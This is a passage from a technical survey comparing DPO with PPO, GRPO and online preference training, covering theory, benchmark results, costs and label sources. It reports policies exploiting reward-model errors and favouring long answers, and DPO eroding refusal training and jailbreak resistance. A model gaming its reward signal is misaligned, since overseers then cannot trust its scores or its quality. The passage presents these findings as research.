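Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues illustrate the problem with three answers that are equally likely under the reference model, where the preference pairs include only the first two. If the data imply that the first should be three times as likely as the second, probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% minimise the loss, but so do 3%, 1% and 96%. Their example uses IPO, and the same argument applies to DPO. RLHF would penalise the second set of probabilities more, because its KL penalty is an average over the policy's own answers. A policy that gave the third answer 96% of the time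 would sample it often and incur a penalty each time.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turned this into a formal separation between DPO and RLHF. DPO's guarantee requires the reference model to give a reasonable probability to every answer that any candidate policy might favour. RLHF needs this only for policies within a limited KL distance of the reference model, provided that the reward model's scores have a ceiling. The separation holds even if DPO's implicit reward is almost exactly right on the answers that the reference model produces. Real language models give every possible answer some probability, so coverage never fails completely, but the guarantee weakens as the ratio of the candidate policy's probabilities to the reference model's grows, and that ratio can be extremely large. DPO can also fail when coverage is good, as in Gopalan's example,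 where the reference model gives each answer a probability of one third.

Worse answers late in training are one practical sign of trouble. In RLHF, over-optimisation means that the reward model's score keeps rising while the answers get worse, often because the policy has learned to produce answers that the reward model overrates. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that over-optimisation can also happen in DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF with seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the results with human-written summaries.

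For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. With a weak KL constraint, the best results often came after training on a quarter of the data, and further training made the summaries worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. IPO deteriorated less than the other two methods, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no over-optimisation. DPO tends to make answers longer, but correcting for length didn't prevent the decline.

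For models of a given size, neither the training loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly correlated strongly with the win rate. A developer therefore has to generate and judge answers to know when to stop training, which brings back some of the work that DPO was supposed to remove.

One repair is to restore the missing penalty by adding a KL term to the DPO loss. Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, estimates this term from answers the policy has just generated, which need no labels. With HyPO, a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate on Reddit summaries rose from 44% to 51%, and its KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. On MT-Bench, a test of chat ability scored out of 10, DPO lowered Llama 3 8B Instruct's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it at 8.09. The drawback is that the policy has to generate text during training.

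*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more cautious method, PEPO, which trains several policies on separate parts of the data and favours answers on which they agree. Its guarantee requires the data to cover just one good policy instead of all candidates, which is a much weaker condition. However, the proof assumes that each answer's probability can be adjusted separately, the same idealisation that Gopalan and colleagues criticise in DPO.

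### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so the margin can widen even as the chosen answer becomes less likely. Log-ratios of −4 for the chosen answer and −9 for the rejected one give the same margin and loss as the earlier example's +2 and −3, but the chosen answer is now about 55 times less likely than under the reference model.

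Earlier researchers had noticed that DPO often makes both the preferred and the rejected answer less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and examines where the probability goes. Razin's team gave models a statement to agree or disagree with in a single token, and trained on one prompt at a time. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and much of it went to "Yes". When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely.

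This happens because of how a model scores tokens. Each token has a vector, and its score is the inner product of that vector with the model's internal state. Training on a preference pair moves the state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. "No" and "Never" both express refusal, so the subtraction largely cancels what their vectors have in common. The remaining direction may have little to do with refusing, and any token whose vector points that way becomes more likely.

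Longer answers behave similarly. Razin and colleagues derived a measure, the CHES score, of how much a pair's two answers overlap in the model's internal states. They trained three models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, and the probability of the chosen answers always fell more in groups with higher scores. The drop was almost unrelated to the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which earlier work had proposed as the cause.

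The effect can undo safety training. The researchers took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and used DPO to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt, and a judge model marked refusals as preferable. In over 70% of pairs, both responses were refusals, so a reward model picked the preferred one. Training lowered the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma 2B from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal was the only goal of the training, so a trade-off against helpfulness doesn't explain the drop.

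Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the least overlap raised refusal rates instead. Adding an SFT term, which directly rewards the chosen answer's probability, prevented the drop but raised refusals less. Pairs of human-labelled responses from a varied set of models caused no displacement. Switching to IPO does not solve the problem, because it produced the same displacement as DPO in the one-token tests. Near-duplicate pairs cause the problem and are also the most likely to be ties, so developers have two reasons to leave them out. The OLMo 3 pairs that pair a large model's answers with a tiny one's should be much less prone to displacement.

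A falling probability isn't always bad, though. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues point out that developers often make the reference model by fine-tuning on the chosen answers. The average log-ratio of those answers is then roughly minus the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy, so it starts at zero and any learning will lower it. In their experiments, win rates improved at first as the chosen answers became less likely, and got worse only later. Song and colleagues add that when the dataset contains only mediocre answers, both the chosen and the rejected ones should lose probability to better answers. They construct a case in which DPO can find the best answer even though it isn't in the training data.

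Later work hasn't solved the problem. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that chosen and rejected answers both became much less likely in both training and test data. The theory of Wills and colleagues guarantees only that a low enough loss makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, and they state that this doesn't show that the model's answers are better.

Two well-known variants address parts of this. ORPO combines SFT on the chosen answers with a preference term in a single stage, so its loss directly rewards making the chosen answer more likely. SimPO addresses a related mismatch: DPO measures probabilities relative to the reference model, but users see only what the policy generates. If the reference model makes the rejected answer 100 times as likely as the chosen one, a gap of 3 between the log-ratios in favor of the chosen answer still leaves the rejected answer about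 5 times as likely. SimPO drops the reference model and compares the answers' average log-probability per token, which also removes the advantage that summed log-probabilities give to short answers. But its loss still depends only on the difference between the two averages, so both answers can still become less likely.

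## DPO compared with RLHF in later experiments

DPO slightly outperformed PPO in the 2023 experiments, but these used small models and PPO baselines of uncertain quality. PPO did better in most of the larger comparisons that followed. Later work suggests that much of PPO's advantage comes from training on answers the model has just written, which DPO can do too.

### PPO and DPO in 2024

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* tried to explain why DPO did so well on academic benchmarks when the most successful chat models used PPO. Part of its explanation was that PPO had been poorly tuned. On APPS, a set of programming problems, untuned PPO could easily have lost to DPO, because with a small batch size it cut Code Llama 34B's success rate on the easiest problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages brought the rate back to 38.1%, a larger batch raised it to 42.3%, and letting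 the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%.

The alignment tests used Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 compared responses from models trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, and preferred PPO's 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with the rest ties. The tests also used SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. According to the dataset's own scoring models, DPO's responses were safe 95.8% of the time and PPO's 99.5%. The helpfulness scores were −2.12 for the SFT model, −2.86 for DPO and +1.69 for PPO, so DPO made the model safer but somewhat less helpful, while PPO improved both.

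DPO also needed more preparation than PPO. Starting from the original model, DPO reached a safety rate of 55.4%, while PPO reached 99.5%. DPO reached 95.8% after the researchers fine-tuned the model on the dataset's safe responses and then removed pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe.

The gap was wider in the capability tests, which were on code. The researchers used iterative DPO, in which the model writes new programs, test cases sort them into correct and incorrect, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. On the hardest APPS problems, Code Llama 34B solved 3.9% after SFT, 3.7% after iterative DPO and 9.1% after PPO. On CodeContests, a harder set, the figures were 15.2%, 3.2% and 22.4% respectively, and ordinary DPO scored zero because the model wrote meaningless snippets. The zero appears to reflect a failed training run, so it is weak evidence of how DPO performs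 when training succeeds. PPO's reward also came directly from the test cases, so this experiment compares DPO with RLVR, not RLHF.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a broader comparison using Tülu 2 13B, an open chat model. They trained it with DPO on five preference datasets, and trained PPO's reward models on the same pairs. PPO's average score across 11 benchmarks was higher than DPO's on every dataset, by 0.7 points overall. The table shows PPO's score minus DPO's, first for three alignment measures and then for two capability measures.

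| Dataset | Safety | Truthfulness | Instruction following | Reasoning | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | +0.6 | −2.0 | +0.7 | 0.0 | +4.0 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | +12.1 | −2.7 | −1.1 | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| Anthropic dialogue | −0.6 | −2.0 | +0.4 | +1.0 | +1.7 |
| Nectar | −0.7 | −8.0 | −1.0 | +5.4 | +6.6 |
| UltraFeedback | −0.1 | +2.2 | +1.6 | +1.1 | +1.8 |
| Average | +2.3 | −2.5 | +0.1 | +1.3 | +2.9 |

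PPO's lead is in capability, and it beat DPO on coding with all five datasets. Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO models wrote out a chain of thought more often on reasoning problems, which may explain some of the gain in reasoning. The alignment results are mixed. DPO was more truthful on four of the five datasets, and PPO's advantage in safety comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, where volunteers seem to have often preferred toxic answers. Both methods learned that preference, but DPO learned it more strongly. Its safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3, while PPO's fell to 79.4.

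The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. With DPO alone, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. PPO's overall lead over DPO was 1.2 points on UltraFeedback, the best of the datasets, and no larger on any other. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical review, cites the study as showing that DPO can match PPO when the preference data is good, but these results don't support that claim.

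PPO can also use larger reward models and unlabelled prompts, which DPO can't. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53% to 58%, although the average over all benchmarks rose by only 0.6 points. When Ivison and colleagues took prompts from GSM8K's training set and scored the answers with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy reached 62%, compared with 46% after SFT.

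### Online DPO

Ordinary, offline DPO learns from a fixed set of preference pairs. In online DPO, the current policy generates several answers to each prompt. A language model, reward model or answer checker picks a better and a worse one, and the policy trains on that pair with the usual DPO loss. The updated policy then generates the next batch. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes an early version in which the policy generates two answers and a language model chooses between them.

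Online DPO therefore loses much of DPO's simplicity. The policy has to generate text during training, and open-ended tasks again require a reward model or judge model, though people don't have to label the new pairs.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested how recent the training answers need to be. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they varied how often they updated the copy of the model that writes the answers. They updated it after every step in online training, every 5, 10 or 100 steps in semi-online training, and never in offline training. They also ran GRPO, always online. For mathematics, a program checked the answers. For chat, a public reward model scored answers to 1,000 real user prompts, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each.

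| Training | MATH500 (accuracy, %) | AlpacaEval 2 (judge: GPT-4) | Arena-Hard (judge: GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

The first column comes from models trained on mathematics, and the other two come from models trained on chat. On MATH500, the differences among the last three rows are within the margin of error. Online DPO scored highest on one chat benchmark and GRPO on the other. Offline DPO was clearly behind on all three benchmarks. Its pairs came from the starting model and were labelled by the same labeller as the online pairs, so its disadvantage comes from training on answers that no longer match what the policy produces as it changes.

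The chat scores should be read with some caution, because the reward model gives long answers higher scores and the policy learned to write them. Lanchantin and colleagues corrected for length when they chose which checkpoint to keep, and AlpacaEval 2 also corrects for it. Online DPO on chat alone lowered MATH500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both tasks at once avoided this drop and gave 57.3% on MATH500 and 57.1 on Arena-Hard.

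These results are hard to reconcile with the failure of iterative DPO on code a year earlier, but the handling of prompts the model failed may partly explain the difference. When none of the model's programs passed the tests, the code researchers used a solution from the dataset as the chosen answer, so the policy trained on text it would rarely have written itself. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped prompts for which the model produced no correct answer.

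### Why a reward model should help at all

In Meta's experiments, the reward model had learned from separate data, so each score it gave a new answer provided the policy with some information from that data. If a reward model learns only from the pairs that DPO trains on, its scores can't contain any information about human preferences beyond what is in those pairs. Answers sampled from the policy add no human judgement either, so using a reward model could lose information about preferences but not gain any.

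Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that RLHF and DPO produce the same policy, regardless of the number of preference pairs, if three conditions hold. The reward model and the policy must be able to express the same set of rewards, the policy model must be able to represent the best policy, and training must find the exact optimum.

They then tested whether this holds in practice, using Pythia models that summarise Reddit posts. The reward model started from the same SFT model as the policy and learned from the same pairs. To rule out differences between optimisers, they used the DPO loss for the online runs too. The policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new training pair. GPT-4o judged the results. Online training beat offline DPO by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap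 stayed about the same when they trained on smaller fractions of the data. A round of online training even improved a model already trained with offline DPO on the same pairs.

Several explanations for the benefit of online training seem inadequate. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, so the benefit doesn't seem to come from having more samples. Online and offline runs used the same form of regularisation, so the weaker KL constraint in offline DPO can't fully explain it. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) had concluded that the model's own samples are valuable in themselves, but Swamy and colleagues object that nobody has explained how they could be when their labels come from the old data.

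Their own explanation is that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. In a maze, a judge only needs to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas a walker needs to know which way to turn at every junction. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, so a reward model can learn a simple rule for judging answers from the preference pairs. Reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that are optimal for some simple rule, while DPO searches among all policies with the same amount of data.

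DPO's implicit reward is also a reward model, but it is a sum over tokens, and each token's value depends on how well the rest of the answer is likely to turn out, so learning it is as hard as learning the policy. Consistent with this, Swamy and colleagues found that ordinary reward models predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit reward when both were trained on the same pairs. They also found that a reward model much smaller than the policy chose among summaries about as well as one the size of the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is easier than writing them.

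If the explanation is right, online training should stop helping when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they cut the summaries to two words, which makes writing easy, and the advantage of online training shrank to about one point. Then they replaced the preference labels with ROUGE-L, a score for how closely a summary's wording follows a human-written reference. Scoring well on ROUGE-L requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online training brought no improvement in this case.

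But other things also changed in both cases. Two-word summaries leave little room for one model to be better than another. A reward model that has never seen the reference summary for a new post may be bad at predicting ROUGE-L, in which case online training would fail under almost any theory. Swamy and colleagues did check that the policy had not reached its ceiling, and found that more offline training still raised the score slightly. They claim only that this hypothesis has the least evidence against it, which seems fair.

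Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, question the assumption that both models can express what they need to. With unlimited data, they prove the following:

- If the reward model can express the true reward but the policy can't express the best policy, RLHF does at least as well as DPO. Online DPO doesn't always close the gap.
- If the policy is adequate and the reward model isn't, DPO does at least as well as RLHF.
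- If both fall short and can express exactly the same rewards, RLHF and offline DPO tie, and online DPO can beat them both.

Experiments with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) reproduced the first two patterns by freezing parts of the policy or the reward model. So a generation-verification gap isn't always a reason to prefer RLHF. A reward model is worth having when it is better than the implicit reward DPO would have learned.

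Shi and colleagues do think this is the usual case when data is limited. They construct a task in which the reward depends on only k of d possible features. A reward model's error then shrinks in proportion to k log d / n, where n is the number of preference pairs, and DPO's error in proportion to d / n. With 1,000 features of which 50 matter, these are roughly 345 / n and 1,000 / n, ignoring constants. DPO doesn't benefit from the reward depending on so few features because its token values mix the reward with the reference model's probabilities. However, the faster rate requires an estimator that is impractical to compute. For a practical one, the error bound shrinks only in proportion to 1 / √n, so the proven advantage disappears when pairs are plentiful.

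They also apply their theory to the 2023 film review experiment and attribute DPO's win to PPO's weak reward model. This can't be the full explanation, because DPO also beat the version of PPO that received the true reward.

### Comparisons from 2026

Recent comparisons are mostly between DPO and GRPO, often as side experiments. On capability, DPO has done slightly better in some narrow settings. *StatLLaMA* (2026), which adapts a language model to statistics, reports 57.9% on GSM8K after DPO and between 54.0% and 57.2% after three versions of GRPO, all starting from the same SFT model. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to write plans for another system to carry out, and the success rate was 21% with DPO and 18% with GRPO. The paper's explanation is that the planner only has to rank plans for the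 same instruction, while the size of the reward varies a lot between instructions.

*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) measured something closer to alignment: whether models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters keep to the text they are given. DPO improved this most and GRPO hardly at all. But DPO's best result, close to the maximum, was on questions like those in its training data. Most of the GRPO runs rewarded related goals, such as correct answers or citations, so the study compares training signals as much as algorithms.

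The broadest of these tests showed almost no difference between the methods. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) scored models on eight kinds of task, from mathematics to role-play. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 6.33 before any of this training, 6.45 after DPO, 6.36 after GRPO and 6.23 after PPO. SmolLM 3B started at 4.84 and rose to 4.94 with PPO, but fell to 4.70 with DPO and 4.69 with GRPO. The gaps are small and the ranking changes with the model, so these results don't favour any method.

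### What each method costs

The methods differ in how many networks a run needs and how much text the policy has to write.

| Method | Networks besides the policy and reference model | Answers written during training |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | None | None |
| Online DPO | A reward or judge model, unless a program checks answers | At least two per prompt, of which it trains on two |
| GRPO | A reward model, unless a program checks answers | A group per prompt, and it trains on all of them |
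| PPO | A reward model and a value function | One or more per prompt |

PPO needs more compute than DPO, mainly because it has to generate answers during training. With a 13-billion-parameter policy and about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs, DPO took Ivison and colleagues 9 hours, while PPO took three days on a pod of 256 TPU v3 units, plus about 10 hours to train the reward model. If the DPO run used a pod of the same size, PPO used about nine times as much compute. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* gives a range of four to eight times. Generating answers took over 95% of PPO's training time.

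Ivison and colleagues cut a PPO run from 60 hours to 12 by generating answers in batches eight times as large, but the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, about the same as DPO's 61.0. Semi-online DPO looks like a better compromise. The model can write many answers in parallel while training continues, and in Meta's mathematics runs, updating the answer-generating copy of the model only every 100 steps did not reduce accuracy. Online DPO also needs less memory per training step than GRPO because it trains on two answers instead of a whole group.

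The effort of tuning is harder to measure. For DPO, Ivison and colleagues tried a few values of β and the learning rate and ended up with settings that others had already published. PPO required further decisions about batch size, the value function and how to treat truncated answers. Training with PPO for more than one pass over the prompts sometimes made the model collapse. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw online DPO training diverge suddenly as well, and updating every 100 steps worked for mathematics but was too unstable for chat.

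### DPO in current training recipes

Lambert's online RLHF Book describes post-training as three stages: SFT, then preference fine-tuning, then RLVR. DPO is used in the second stage, as in Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, where it is an alternative to PPO and other forms of RLHF. In earlier open models such as Zephyr and Tülu 2, DPO was the final stage, so its role has narrowed even where developers still use it.

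Others also use online reinforcement learning for preferences. According to Lanchantin and colleagues, DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO on tasks with and without checkable answers. Swamy and colleagues observed in early 2025 that the developers of the most capable models almost always trained a reward model and then ran online reinforcement learning. Companies keep much of this work private, so it is hard to say how common DPO is in commercial models today.

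The rise of RLVR has probably made DPO's lower cost less of an advantage. The reinforcement learning for R1 took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of what DeepSeek used to pretrain the underlying model. For OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, it took four weeks on 200 GPUs, or roughly 134,000 GPU hours. A developer that already has systems to generate and score answers at that scale saves less by using DPO in the preference stage. A nine-hour DPO run on a fixed dataset is still very attractive to a small team without such systems.

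## Preference pairs made without human labellers

DPO training can be so cheap that the labels become the main expense. The nine-hour run on UltraFeedback used about 60,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4. Human comparisons would have cost at least $60,000 at Lambert's price. Developers have found several ways to choose between answers without paying labellers, although they usually still rely on human judgement at some other stage.

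### Labels from a stronger model

In an early example, Anthropic's Constitutional AI (December 2022), a model labelled preference pairs using a set of written principles. Anthropic used these labels only for harmlessness and kept human labels for helpfulness. It trained a reward model on the labels because DPO did not exist yet, but they would have worked just as well for DPO.

UltraFeedback extended the idea to general chat in 2023. Several models answered each prompt, and GPT-4 scored the answers on written criteria such as truthfulness and helpfulness. Zephyr-β's training pairs used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and a random pick from the rest as the rejected one. Zephyr-β, the model that showed DPO worked, therefore needed no new human preference labels.

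*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI used the same recipe for Tülu 3. Models with up to 72 billion parameters answered 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scored the answers, at a cost of about $10,000, or roughly four cents per prompt. DPO on the resulting pairs raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.0. The price depends on the judge and on the length of the answers. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (Fan, Li et al., 2026) estimates that GPT-4o could write and judge a 340,000-pair version of UltraFeedback for about $2,200, or less than a cent per pair.

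Human judgement still enters through the criteria, which people write, and through the judge's own training.

### A model that judges its own answers

Whoever trains the strongest model has no stronger judge to turn to. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had one model both write the answers and score them. They began with the base version of Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. Each round then had four steps:

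1. A separate chat model invents new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores every answer out of 5, using a written rubric, and the researchers average three such scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a pair, unless they tie, and DPO trains the model on the pairs.

The updated model writes and scores the answers in the next round. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compared the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, its win rate was 9.9% after fine-tuning, 15.4% after one round of DPO on 3,964 pairs, and 20.4% after a second round on 6,942 pairs. Mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve, which Yuan and colleagues take as a sign that the method mainly helps a model use what it already knows. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also describes existing self-rewarding methods as poor at mathematics,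 and has the judge score individual reasoning steps instead.

None of the 10,906 pairs has a human label, but human preferences influenced the judge. The researchers made its scoring examples from answers people had already ranked, and kept only the examples whose scores gave the same ranking. They say this data isn't strictly necessary, though it improved the results. The 3,200 demonstrations were also the ones human raters had ranked highest.

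The obvious worry is that a model grading itself will reinforce its own mistakes. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a stripped-down version in which the reward for an answer is simply the log-probability that the model already gives it. With the current policy as the reference model, the formula for the best policy becomes

π_next(y|x) ∝ π_now(y|x)^(1 + 1/β)

If β is 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. If there are two possible answers, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, the first rises to 69% after one round and 84% after two. This helps if the model's most probable answer is usually right. When that answer is wrong, training still makes it more probable, because the reward contains no outside information.

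A judge with a rubric can do better than this, since judging an answer is often easier than writing one, but it can still fall behind the policy it is judging. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) says that if the judge stops improving, its feedback stops being useful and the policy learns to exploit its errors. Meta-Rewarding, a later method, tries to prevent this by giving the model a third role, judging its own judgements, and using DPO to train it on the better ones. It also corrects separately for the judge's bias toward long answers. Yuan and colleagues expect the gains to level off, and two rounds of DPO are too few to show whether quality would then start to fall.

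### Human demonstrations and checked solutions

Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN) needs no judge because it assumes that a human-written answer is always better than the model's own. In the procedure *NeMo-Aligner* (2024) describes, the model answers each prompt in an ordinary SFT dataset. The human answer becomes the chosen one and the model's answer the rejected one, and training uses the DPO loss. After each round, the trained policy becomes the new reference model and writes new rejected answers.

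SPIN therefore reuses demonstrations the model has already been trained to imitate. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) reports that, on several benchmarks, SPIN beat models trained with additional human data or AI feedback. The paper also proves that training converges only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the human ones. Chosen and rejected answers are then indistinguishable, so SPIN cannot take the model beyond human performance. A model that already writes better answers than the demonstrators would get worse, because the worse answer in each pair would be labelled as chosen. SPIN needs no human preference labels, but people must write all the chosen answers.

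For questions with a known solution, a program can label the answers. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), the model writes several chains of thought for each question, and those that reach the correct result are preferred to those that don't. Training combines the DPO loss with a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen answer, which counteracts likelihood displacement. The updated model then writes the answers for the next round. The paper reports better results than SFT or standard DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues used the same kind of pair in their mathematics experiments, and both offline and online DPO raised accuracy.

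Here humans supply questions and reference solutions, which record facts rather than preferences. As with RLVR, the drawback is that most requests have no checkable answer. A correct result is also weak evidence that the reasoning behind it was good. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) trained reasoning models on pairs written by a stronger and a weaker model, and found that the correctness of the final answers did not explain the gains. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gap in reasoning quality, such as how coherently one step follows another, worked about as well as training on all 16,500. An answer key cannot measure coherence, so selecting pairs this way again requires a judge.

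### A stronger model's answer over a weaker one's

Delta learning labels answers by the size of the model that wrote them. A larger model and a smaller one from the same family answer each prompt, and the larger model's answer is always the chosen one. Geng and colleagues proposed that the model in training learns from the difference in quality between the two answers, and that the chosen answer can even be worse than what that model would write.

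The first test measured the number of bold headings in an answer, which is easy to count. Llama 3.2 3B normally used 5.9. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the number to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. When both answers had three headings, the number hardly changed. DPO had learned from the difference between the answers in each pair and exaggerated it far beyond any example, which is useful if the preferred answers are more accurate and harmful if they are longer.

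Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the claim for logistic regression, a simple classifier defined by a single direction. Training on the preference pairs moves the student along the difference between its two teachers' directions. The better teacher's direction is closer to the correct one, so the difference points partly toward the correct one too, and in many dimensions the teachers' errors rarely line up with the student's. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of pairs of teachers with accuracies of 70% and 60% improve a student that is already 80% accurate.

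The main experiment started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B and used the same prompts as the GPT-4o recipe. The last column of the table is the average score on three tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

| Preference pairs | Average of 11 benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2 | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 57.2 | 12.2 | 90.1 |
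| Strong models' answers, judged by GPT-4o | 63.0 | 32.8 | 79.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 36.1 | 74.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 24.9 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 15.8 | 89.2 |

The pairs from two small Qwen models matched the GPT-4o pairs on capability, even though the 3B model is about as good as the SFT model overall and the 1.5B model is much worse. When GPT-4o relabelled the same answers, it agreed with the size rule 80.5% of the time, and training on its labels gave a score of 62.9. Widening the quality gap between the two answers helped until the gap reached about half a point on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and made little difference after that. Preferring a 72B model's answers to those of a 32B or 14B model made the 8B model worse. Both answers in each pair were probably far better than the 8B model's own, and DPO made both less likely.

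A larger model is usually more capable, but it doesn't necessarily behave better. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model (scoring 57.6 against 71.1), so on this measure the size rule marked the worse model's responses as preferred. That can't fully explain the drop in jailbreak resistance, because resistance also fell with the Llama pairs, where the larger model is safer, and with the GPT-4o pairs. Geng and colleagues suspect that the prompts, which all these datasets share, are responsible.

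The Allen Institute then used delta learning for OLMo 3, with Qwen3 32B writing the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. According to the developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), the reasoning model had by then learned all it could from imitation. Further SFT on the chosen answers lowered the 7B model's average from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The model trained with DPO was still ahead after 1,000 steps of RLVR, averaging 74.1 against 71.9 without the DPO stage, although these last two figures come from single runs.

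For the chat version, the developers compared the size rule with a GPT judge. They first modernised the UltraFeedback recipe with a better judge and better models to write the answers. This brought no improvement over their old data because nearly all the answers were now good, so the rejected ones hardly differed from the chosen ones. Adding weak models to the pool and always rejecting the worst answer raised the average from 55.4 to 57.4. The size rule alone gave 57.6, and combining the two kinds of pair gave 60.4, so the model seems to learn different things from each.

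The most serious challenge to delta learning came in October 2026, when Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues published *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They took a dataset designed for OLMo 2 1B, in which the answers came from many models and had been ranked by a judge, and rewrote the answers using one pair of models at a time. DPO on the original data raised the model's average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. With data from a single pair, the average fell by 0.1 points across the pairs they tried. Six other models, with up to 8 billion parameters, also did worse when trained on single-pair data than on the original.

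Their explanation is that two models differ in habits as well as in quality. If the larger model shows some habit in a share p of its answers and the smaller one in a share q, then a classifier that looks only at the habit can guess the label with accuracy

1/2 + |p − q|/2

For example, if the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone predict the label 75% of the time. More data doesn't help, because the same two models write every pair. Curci and colleagues found that the chosen answer was longer in 82% of the Qwen3 pairs, compared with 55% in the original dataset. For one pair of models, formatting alone perfectly separated chosen from rejected answers to mathematics problems. During training, the implicit reward's ranking accuracy was about 27 percentage points higher on the single-pair examples, without a matching gain on benchmarks.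 This is consistent with the trained model learning to recognise which model wrote an answer.

Drawing the answers from nine models of varying ability, still with no judge, improved the average for three of the four retrained models. The gains were small, from 0.8 to 2.0 points in the best case, and well below those from judged data. Removing the habits directly would have been a stronger test, but there were too many to list.

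It isn't clear why these results differ so much from the earlier ones. One difference is length. In Geng and colleagues' best dataset, the chosen answers were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones (709 tokens against 777), so DPO could not improve its loss just by favouring long answers. The OLMo 3 developers limited the difference in length for the chat version and mixed in judged pairs. Delta learning seems to work when the models differ mainly in quality, which a developer can't assume.

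### Pairs cut from web text

Fan and colleagues made pairs without using a model to write the answers. They cut mathematical web pages into stretches of 1,536 tokens and used the first 512 tokens of each as a prompt. For each prompt, the chosen answer is the text that followed it on the page, and the rejected answers are the continuations of the other stretches in the same batch. A batch of 32 stretches therefore gives 32 × 31 = 992 pairs. The full run used 11 million tokens, or about 7,000 stretches.

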